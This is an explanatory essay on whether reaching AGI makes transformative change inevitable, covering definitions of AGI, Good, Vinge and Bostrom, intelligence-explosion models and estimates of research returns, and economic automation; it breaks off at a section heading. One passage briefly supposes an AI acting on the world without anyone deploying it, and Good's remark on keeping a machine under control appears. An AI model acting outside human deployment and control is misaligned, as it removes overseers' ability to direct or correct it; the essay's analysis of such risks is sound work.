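# Pivotal-threshold arguments: does reaching AGI make transformative change inevitable?

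## What does it mean to call AGI a pivotal threshold?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. A pivotal-threshold argument is an argument that reaching AGI, or some other level of AI capability, is enough to bring transformative change, meaning a change in technology and economic life at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. On this view, once such systems exist, technical progress speeds up, automation spreads, and society ends up very different whatever else happens.

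The statistician I. J. Good published the core of the idea in 1965, and Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, turned it into a claim of inevitability in the 1980s and 1990s. It has become more pressing because some people in the industry now say that AGI has been reached. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and the field has no generally accepted test.

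### The argument in five premises

People usually state the argument in a sentence or two, which hides how much it assumes. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. AI comes to match humans at nearly all cognitive work, including AI research.
2. Developers can copy such AI and run it fast, so it adds greatly to research effort.
3. The added effort outruns the rising difficulty of further progress, and other limits.
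4. Firms, governments and individuals deploy the results widely enough to automate most work.
5. Nobody able to stop this does so.

The mention of AI research in premise 1 is important because a system could be a superb lawyer and accountant without changing the pace of AI progress.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) made the case for premise 2 in *The Future of Humanity*, using the example of "uploads", human minds scanned and run as software. Copying an upload would take minutes or hours, and the copy would start with all the original's skills, whereas a human researcher takes decades to raise and train. The same argument applies to a trained AI model, which is already software. Computing power limits the number of copies, since each one needs hardware to run on.

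Premise 3 is about how much progress this extra effort produces. A hundred times as many researchers need not produce a hundred times as much progress, because they may duplicate each other's work, wait for the same scarce hardware, or find that the easy discoveries have already been made.

Premise 4 concerns what happens outside the laboratory. Bostrom thinks humanity will probably obtain most of the important capabilities that are physically possible, but he adds that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone uses it.

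Short statements of the argument tend to leave out premise 5 because the phrase "whatever else happens" already implies it. Vinge defended the premise by appeal to competition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), arguing that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. Bostrom reached a similar view by asking what a refusal would take. Enough people would have to want it, and it would have to bind every country and every underground movement, and last. Those conditions are demanding, but Bostrom was asking what could hold technology back for thousands of years, and delaying AGI by a decade would take much less.

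The argument depends on some of its five premises more than others. Suppose premise 3 fails, so that AI systems speed up AI research for a while, but the gains then fade and AI stays at roughly human level. Firms could still use that AI to automate most work, and the result might well be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Transformative change could therefore happen without the research feedback loop, but it is much harder to see how it could happen without deployment. The main possibility is an AI that acts on the world without anyone deploying it, which is roughly what Vinge feared.

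### What counts as AGI?

Definitions of AGI differ in the tasks they cover. In 2018, OpenAI defined it as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's definition refers to most cognitive tasks, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has described the common view of AGI as matching human performance at all tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares the three and points out that none specifies which human the machine has to match. It could be the best in the world at each task, a person picked at random, or some average.

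Other definitions don't rely on a list of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI with the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and proposes measuring this with the kinds of test psychologists use to measure separate mental abilities in people. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure. By his definition, a machine that does well only after seeing millions of examples has shown little intelligence.

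People can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against several families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under the performance-based family. It did not hold under Chollet's approach, the psychological approach, or Google DeepMind's ranking of systems by both breadth and depth. The result under the economic family was undetermined, because there wasn't enough evidence that AI had replaced labor. One author did all the scoring, so this is more a worked example than a finding.

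The problem remains with newer models. ARC-AGI-3, a test from Chollet's program, requires an AI to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard setup and 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning between requests. Whether a model "matches" a human professional also depends on how often the professional is allowed to fail. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, GPT-6 can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and about 70 minutes at 80%.

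A definition of AGI can set the bar too low for the pivotal-threshold argument. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that existing language models were already AGI, since they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas still thinks so. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early chatbot was general but not very good. That is a sensible use of the word. But if AGI arrived by 2023, it did not by itself bring an industrial revolution within three years, and anyone who wants to keep the argument has to raise the threshold or allow for a long delay.

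A definition can also assume the conclusion. If AGI does not count as having arrived until AI has actually replaced people in most jobs, then "AGI will transform the economy" is true by definition and tells us nothing. Definitions with money in them run the same risk. Leaked documents showed that Microsoft and OpenAI had a $100 billion definition of AGI, which *Pathways to AGI* connects to an agreement limiting Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI exists. (Brockman told reporters in September 2026 that the term no longer has any bearing on that agreement, Huxiu writes, and is now more of a spiritual concept.)

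The argument needs a definition between these two, one based on capability alone but demanding enough to include AI research. "Matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work" fits, though it is vague at the edges. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to definitions of this kind because human cognition is not really general and because the word "cognitive" excludes physical tasks such as locomotion. The first objection matters little here, since the argument depends on whether AI can do research and most office work, whether or not we call that ability "general". The second is more serious, because a great deal of work is physical and premise 4 says "most work". Some people think no definition will help, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who deny that AGI marks a milestone at all.

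### Four claims that people run together

Capability is what a system can do when tested, while impact is what changes in the world because people use it. An older expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites shows how far apart people can expect the two to be. The respondents' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but they did not give full automation of labor even odds until 2116. That is a long time for better and cheaper machines not to replace all human workers, though some of the 69-year gap probably reflects how the survey worded its questions, and both dates predate much of the recent progress.

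When people say that AGI will change everything, they may mean that the change will be large, fast, discontinuous, or certain. None of these implies another. The Industrial Revolution, for example, was enormous but took generations.

In this debate, a "large" change usually means a change in the growth rate of the whole economy. By Bostrom's figures, the world economy has doubled roughly every 20 years since the Industrial Revolution, and it doubled far more slowly before then. Another shift of that kind would count as transformative, but a very useful new product would not.

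The fast part of the transition is usually called takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, or in which its economic effects surge. Vinge imagined a takeoff of months or even days. How fast a takeoff is doesn't determine when it starts. Bostrom noticed that people who expect a sudden transition nearly always expect it within a few decades, although one could just as well come in three hundred years.

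A discontinuity is a sudden gain on some measure. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Discontinuity is easy to confuse with speed. Suppose an index of AI capability has been doubling every year. On a steady path, it continues to do so. On an accelerating path, the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes six, and each later one takes three. On a jumping path, the index keeps doubling yearly, except that it quadruples overnight after eighteen months. That jump is a discontinuity of two years, because quadrupling would have taken two years at the earlier rate.

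| Path | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Largest gain in one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.2% |
| Accelerating | 2 | 16 | 256 | 0.8% |
| Jumping | 2 | 16 | 32 | 300% |

At two years the accelerating and jumping paths are level. A year later the accelerating path is eight times higher, though it never rose by as much as 1% in a day. So evidence that AI progress comes without jumps is not evidence that it will be slow. The researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed for years about whether AI will jump, but both expect very fast change once AI reaches human level. Growth can also be very fast without becoming infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes curves that eventually overtake every exponential but still have a finite value at every date.

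"Inevitable" can mean that the transformation must happen or only that it probably will. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides believers in transformation along this line. The word can also apply to different events. The claim that AGI is inevitable concerns premise 1, while the claim that transformation is inevitable given AGI assumes premise 1 and concerns the other four. Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture" bears only on the first claim. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Someone who accepts this and thinks AGI is possible should expect AGI sooner or later, but the conjecture doesn't address whether transformation would follow.

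Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be about 59% sure that all five hold, or about 66% sure of the remaining four once AGI exists. These figures are a bit too low as estimates of transformation, because it could also happen by the route that doesn't need premise 3. Still, high confidence in every step only makes transformation probable. The strong reading, on which transformation must follow, requires certainty about every step on the route, including what governments will decide to do.

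### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

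Good's threshold is higher than AGI, because a machine that only equals human researchers does not far surpass the cleverest of them. Anyone who starts the argument at AGI therefore needs premise 2, about copies and speed, to make up the difference. Good had no doubt that the explosion would follow once the machine existed, but he thought it only "more probable than not" that the machine would be built within the twentieth century, which has now ended.

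The weak point in the reasoning is the step from "better" to "explosion". A machine could design a successor 1% better than itself, which designs another 1% better again, with each design taking twice as long as the one before. Every machine in the series would improve on the last, as Good says, but progress would keep slowing.

Vinge's early version explained even less about the mechanism. It appeared in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, and SF Dictionary's *Singularity* preserves the passage: "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own", after which history reaches a "singularity" that nobody can see past, like the center of a black hole. Fisher and Severini recount that Vinge considered the technical process "not important" at the time. Vinge gave reasons in a 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, citing the steady improvement of computer hardware, Good's intelligence explosion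 and the pressure of competition. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

That essay has probably the plainest statement of strong inevitability in the literature: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." The condition in "can" usually gets too little attention. A page earlier, Vinge describes a world in which the Singularity cannot happen. Engineers fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, the performance curves level off, and very powerful machines never "wake up". Vinge also says that without superhuman intelligence the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is close to what people who doubt premise 4 say today.

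Bostrom set out two conditions for Good's step. Intelligence has to grow faster than the difficulty of each further improvement, and the rapid growth has to last long enough to bring about a "posthuman" condition. Positive feedback alone is not enough, because people make the easiest improvements first and each later one takes more work. Fisher and Severini attribute two different conditions to Bostrom, that current trends in technology continue and that superintelligence is feasible. The conditions in Bostrom's discussion of the singularity are stricter, since trends could continue and superintelligence could be feasible while progress toward it stayed slow. The condition about duration is easier to meet if the growth only has to produce a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which is much less than a posthuman condition.

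Premise 3, the condition about difficulty, is the most disputed. Hardly anyone doubts that developers can copy software, and the case against premise 1 weakens with each generation of models. Premise 4 is probably the second most disputed, and most of the objections to it come from economists. But premise 3 divides even people who agree that AI will do research as well as humans can. Fisher and Severini think that much of the disagreement between believers and skeptics is about whether innovations arrive faster than bottlenecks. Ord takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but finds the most extreme kind of growth harder to achieve than recent models had suggested. They would all like to know how much further progress an extra unit of research effort produces, and whether that amount shrinks as the problems get harder.

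## Why would AI research speed up once AI can do it?

Once AI can do AI research, progress would speed up because the research workforce would jump in size, since any computer that runs AI models could run researchers. Each improvement those researchers made to AI software would then let the same computers run more of them, so the workforce would keep growing even if nobody bought another chip. Whether progress would keep getting faster after the initial jump depends on this feedback loop, which is much harder to judge.

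The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, and AI could do the work of millions more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and they allow for an error of a factor of ten either way.

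This assumes that an expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, but it might cost far more. The research organization Forethought gives an example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If the first such systems need thousands of seconds of "thinking" to match one second of an expert's, 10 million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people. The cost would fall as the software improved, so a high initial cost would mainly delay the speedup rather than prevent it.

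Most of the recent work is about a software-driven intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software, with computing hardware held fixed. Hardware would probably keep improving too, but new chips need factories that take years to build, whereas a lab can put a better model to work on research almost immediately.

### The feedback loop in equations

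Forethought illustrates the loop with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, two AIs need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing even though the number of AIs keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish in a month and a half, and if the work keeps rising by half each time, every later doubling is quicker still. In this example, progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

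The standard way to make this precise starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which here usually means software efficiency, the amount of AI work a given amount of computing power can do. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

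The exponent λ describes how well research can be divided among many people. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, the fishing-out effect. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a constant number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises, by about 19% per doubling of A if β is 0.3.

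In Jones's account, technology kept growing despite this because the population, and with it the number of researchers, kept growing. Automation gives L another source. If AIs do all the research, the amount of research labor is computing power, C, multiplied by software efficiency:

L = C·A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and a percentage growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). Keep C fixed, and everything depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, better software raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates. If β is larger, better software still adds researchers, but the problems get harder faster than the researchers multiply.

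People usually write the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. The ratio is convenient because it has a meaning that can be checked against history: r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency has been doubling one and a half times for every doubling of effort, r is 1.5. (Anyone who goes on to read Ord should know that he uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. His r passes 1 at exactly the same point, but the values differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the usual r is 2 and Ord's is 1.3.)

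The equation gives the following doubling times, in months, for four values of β, with λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of six months. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| β | r | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Total for ten doublings | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 28 | after 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 45 | after 90 |
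| 0.6 | 1.0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 | never |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 100 | never |

When each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With β at 0.3, the total is 6/(1 − 0.812), or about 32 months, at which point A reaches a mathematical singularity and becomes infinite. The model must have stopped applying by then, and Ord isn't sure that anyone working in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite.

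In the bottom row, progress slows, and the tenth doubling takes about 15 months. Even so, ten doublings amount to a thousandfold improvement on fixed hardware in a little over eight years.

### How large is r?

The best-known estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in a field, and output by how much less computing power or data it took to reach the same performance. Their central estimates of r are about 1.9 for language models, 1.3 for computer vision, and above 1 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, and 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning.

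Two of the three intervals include values at which progress fizzles, and Ho and Whitfill doubt the quality of the data behind all three. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Academic research effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at the AI companies, so counting more of it would raise r. The output data have problems too, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate and had to assume that software improved at a constant pace.

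Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes each doubling take about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. After eight or nine doublings, which would take about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

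A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers *more* than doubles the pace of progress. λ is in the equation to represent duplicated work, and Jones's model keeps it at or below 1. The ratio of λ to β is easier to estimate than either number alone, so a reasonable check is to hold the ratio fixed and lower λ. The tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months with λ at 1 and about three years with λ at 0.6. Three years is still fast, but the difference is large for anyone planning a response.

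The calculation also leaves out the initial jump in the workforce, since it starts from today's pace. Forethought roughly estimates that the jump alone could shorten the doubling time from six months to one or two. If the first doubling took a month, then even with r at only 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although each doubling would take longer than the last, the five together would produce a roughly thirtyfold gain in under a year.

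All of this assumes that nothing else slows progress. Chan and colleagues list four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that inherently take time. The value of r accounts only for diminishing returns, and some people doubt that it accounts even for those properly.

### Do diminishing returns stop the loop?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that expectations of growth from self-improving AI are wildly ambitious. The most important of the several reasons he gives in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and chips kept improving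 only because research spending rose enormously.

Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AIs doesn't prevent fishing-out, because it is a feature of the problems rather than the researchers. Whoever does the research will find the easy improvements first. Even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

One reply is that Jones's equation already accounts for falling research productivity, which β measures and which compounds in the equation just as Thorstad says it should. But the number of AI researchers compounds as well, and r compares the two. Computer chips show that research productivity can fall eighteenfold while r stays far above the threshold. If capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while an eighteenfold rise in research effort is only a little over four doublings.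 That puts r at about 5, close to the estimates for hardware that Forethought reports. Those figures count spending on equipment as well as labor, so the returns to labor alone would be lower.

This reply doesn't show that r will stay above 1. It must eventually fall, because there is some limit to what fixed hardware can do. Thorstad objects that arguments for an intelligence explosion tend to extrapolate from one moment in history through many orders of magnitude. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, appealed to how much more Alan Turing could design than an average person could, at a time when hardly anyone had made the easy discoveries. Ord's mathematics supports the general objection. Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on the relation between capability and progress over the whole range, so without strong assumptions, measurements over a short stretch can neither confirm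 a singularity nor rule it out.

Little is known about how far AI could improve beyond human level. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes a wide range, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains before reaching the limits. There is some reason to expect a lot of room for improvement. The first AIs able to automate AI research will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses in growing up, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible.

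Thorstad also argues that growth in computing power buys little intelligence. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, for example, and something similar holds for weather prediction and protein folding. But this pattern depends heavily on the choice of scale. As Ord notes, a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, measured by the odds of winning. Measured by the odds themselves, the same chess programs have been improving exponentially, and there may be no fact about which scale is the natural one.

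I think the most important thing about Thorstad's target is how extreme it is.

 

He attacks the hypothesis that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but a pivotal-threshold argument needs much less than that. He also grants that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosopher's reply to this kind of criticism, similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change what AI can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

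### Do experiments need ever more computing power?

AI research requires experiments as well as thinking, and the experiments use a lot of computing power. If the amount of hardware is fixed, a million extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use it.

Economists describe this with a formula in which labor and computing power are partial substitutes, and a parameter ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, an abundance of one input can't fully make up for a shortage of the other. If the two inputs start out equally important, unlimited labor can speed up research by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 when ρ is −0.2. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives about the same figure, roughly thirtyfold, for how much an unlimited supply of godlike AIs could speed up software progress under this formula. If ρ were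 −1, the limit would be only twofold, so the conclusion depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in a paper also called *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how readily labor can replace computing power in AI research. They fitted two versions of the model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version implied that labor can readily replace computing power, and the other that it hardly can at all. Chan and colleagues conclude from this that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that it's unclear whether they do.

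Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input. Under a moderate assumption about substitution, the relevant returns are then only a third of r, which puts all their estimates below 1. The tenfold speed-up in 17 months omits this adjustment. With it, each doubling takes almost 50% longer than the one before, so progress slows instead of accelerating.

The main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If an algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Doubling efficiency then doubles both the labor and the number of experiments, and the adjustment disappears.

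Whether this works depends on how large an experiment must be to be informative. Imagine a lab whose hardware can run a hundred experiments, each using 1% as much computing power as its largest training run. If software efficiency doubles and the lab can still learn what it needs from models of the old quality, it can run two hundred experiments. But if experiments must use 1% as much computing power as the largest run to be useful, and that run still uses all the hardware, the lab will have better models but can still run only a hundred experiments.

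OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests that researchers can learn a lot about large models from small experiments. But some of the most valuable ideas help mainly at large scale. One study retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for an efficiency gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. If growth in hardware made those gains possible, historical estimates of r are too high for a world where hardware stops growing.

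Forethought's best guess for r was between 1 and 4 before considering any of this, and between 0.5 and 2 after. The second range seems a fair summary of how little the data settle. Ho and Whitfill would like to see experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover. These would be expensive, but we would learn more from them than from another model fitted to the same few data points.

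Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. But recent models have learned mathematics and coding largely from their own attempts, because a computer can check whether an answer is right. AI research has some of the same advantage, which biology mostly lacks, since an AI can make a change to a training program and measure the result.

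### Efficiency and capability

The equation for automated research treats a better AI as equivalent to more AIs. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, thinks this is implausible. It would mean that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

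If only efficiency improves, AIs need very little computing power to do their share of the work, but people still have to do the rest, and the human part soon limits the speed of the whole project. (Similar bottleneck tasks matter in the wider economy.) If only capability improves, AI can do nearly every task, but the same computing power has to cover all of them, so the lab has no more AI labor than before and has to spread it across more tasks.

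Each side has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli calculates r for efficiency by dividing efficiency's growth rate, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by the growth rate of research staff at the leading labs, 0.86. The result is 1.07, barely above 1.

Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with 50% probability. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, has tracked it for years. Given how the tasks in METR's collection vary in length, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, after removing growth that came from more computing power and allowing for how much the remaining human tasks slow the rest.

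Both numbers are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. That figure is the share of simulations that produce an intelligence explosion under a particular choice of input ranges, and Tadepalli explicitly says it is not the probability of one. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than any human at choosing what to research, which could make one more likely.

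The finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. But the evidence on efficiency is also the weakest, with estimates of its rate of progress differing by a factor of ten. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress explodes in the model, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

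### How short can a generation get?

Jones's equation is continuous, so every small improvement in software immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Real AI development happens in steps, because a lab has to design, train and test a new model before it can help. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and shows that it matters more than people had recognized.

If the generation time has a minimum, however short, there can be no singularity, because only finitely many generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount, however large. For growth to reach infinity in finite time, generations must shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many of them fit. If the first lasts six months, the next three, and so on, each half as long as the one before, they all fit into a year. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on,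 they shrink too slowly, and their total length has no limit.

In the earlier example with β at 0.3, the continuous equation has a singularity at 32 months, when efficiency becomes infinite. The singularity disappears if the same equation is applied in steps of three months, about the length of a long training run today. Efficiency is then about 135 times its starting level after 33 months and almost 900 times after 39 months. This is still extraordinarily fast, and the growth rate is still rising.

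Forethought thinks training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a lab can train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Labs can also improve a model after its main training run, which is much quicker. Ord agrees that the time between generations can shrink but doubts that it can get anywhere near zero. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but that alone brings only limited gains, and more important improvements, such as better training methods or new chipmaking technology, take months to decades.

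Ord therefore expects growth to be exponential at human speed, to accelerate as AI takes over the research and the generation time falls, and then to settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time can't fall any further. He expects it to level off eventually as it approaches some ceiling. This is much less dramatic than a vertical line on a graph, but it isn't reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, we would get a decade of progress every year.

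### The threshold is a ratio, and AGI is a level

In all these models, progress accelerates if software improves faster than the difficulty of improving it rises. This threshold is a ratio of two rates, whereas AGI is a level of ability. The two are connected, since the feedback loop isn't complete until AI does most of the research, but they need not be reached at the same time.

AGI could arrive with r below 1. In that case, progress would jump because of all the new researchers and then slow down. This outcome is more likely if AGI comes late, because r falls as researchers use up the available improvements.

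The loop could also become self-sustaining before AGI. The equations include only AI research, so an AI could be excellent at that and mediocre at law, medicine and everything else. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the research tasks, but an explosion still happens if that share shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation are still below what a self-sustaining acceleration would need, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Those systems still fail at some research tasks that experienced people can do.

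Crossing the threshold at r = 1 also makes little difference at first. In the worked example, if β is 0.59, just below λ, then r is slightly above 1 and the model blows up, but only after 72 years. If β is 0.61, r is slightly below 1 and the model never blows up. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 58 months in the first case and 62 in the second, so someone could live through all of them without being able to tell which side of the threshold they were on.

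How far r is from 1 and the size of the initial jump both matter much more. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, as in the table, it takes more than two years to make AI software 32 times as efficient. In Forethought's fizzle scenario, with r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the same gain takes ten months.

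## Would automation spread through the whole economy?

In most growth models, labor is the one input an economy can't simply make more of. Firms can build more machines, but if the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less output than the one before because fewer people are free to run it. If AGI could do all the work people do, firms could build labor the way they build other equipment, and this limit would disappear.

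A textbook economy in which workers earn two-thirds of all income has the production function

Y = A K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labor and A is productivity. Doubling K alone raises output by only 26%. If machines can do everything, the equation becomes Y = A K, and doubling the machines doubles output every time. Economists call this an "AK" economy, and it grows at i·A − δ a year, where i is the share of output that it invests and δ is the share of machines that wear out.

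How fast the economy would grow under full automation depends on the price of the machines. Suppose the economy invests a fifth of its output and 5% of machines wear out each year. If a machine produces output worth its own cost every year, the economy grows by 15% a year. If a machine takes two and a half years to produce that much, roughly the ratio of capital to output in rich economies today, the economy grows by only 3% a year. So full automation at today's ratio would not produce dramatic growth at first. But the yearly output from each dollar of machinery rises as the technology improves, and Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that the growth rate then keeps rising too. In a review of models of this kind, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating only research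 might not.

In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay from April 2026, the economist Tom Cunningham estimates how AGI would affect GDP. He defines AGI more broadly than the usual cognitive-work definition, as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He starts with 100 million AGIs, about the number of high-end AI chips likely to exist in 2030, and assumes that number doubles every year. By his figures, GDP soon grows by a third a year, then roughly doubles every year once capital catches up. The first figure is too low for his equation, in which doubling labor raises output by 59% (a factor of 2^(2/3)).

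Cunningham counts each chip as one worker, which could be far too generous. But even if it took a hundred chips to match a worker, the yearly doubling would make up the difference in less than seven years. He makes a similar argument about slow adoption. Even if the economy closes only about 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, actual output nearly triples in five years, because potential output has grown to 32 times its starting level. The weak point is the assumption that potential output keeps doubling. That requires somebody to keep paying for twice as many chips each year, and firms that were slow to use AI would have little reason to.

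Economists more often object that some tasks will remain bottlenecks. Cunningham answers that if people are still needed for any task, AGI as he defines it hasn't arrived. That is true, but it leaves open how much would change while machines could do most but not all tasks.

### The bottleneck calculation

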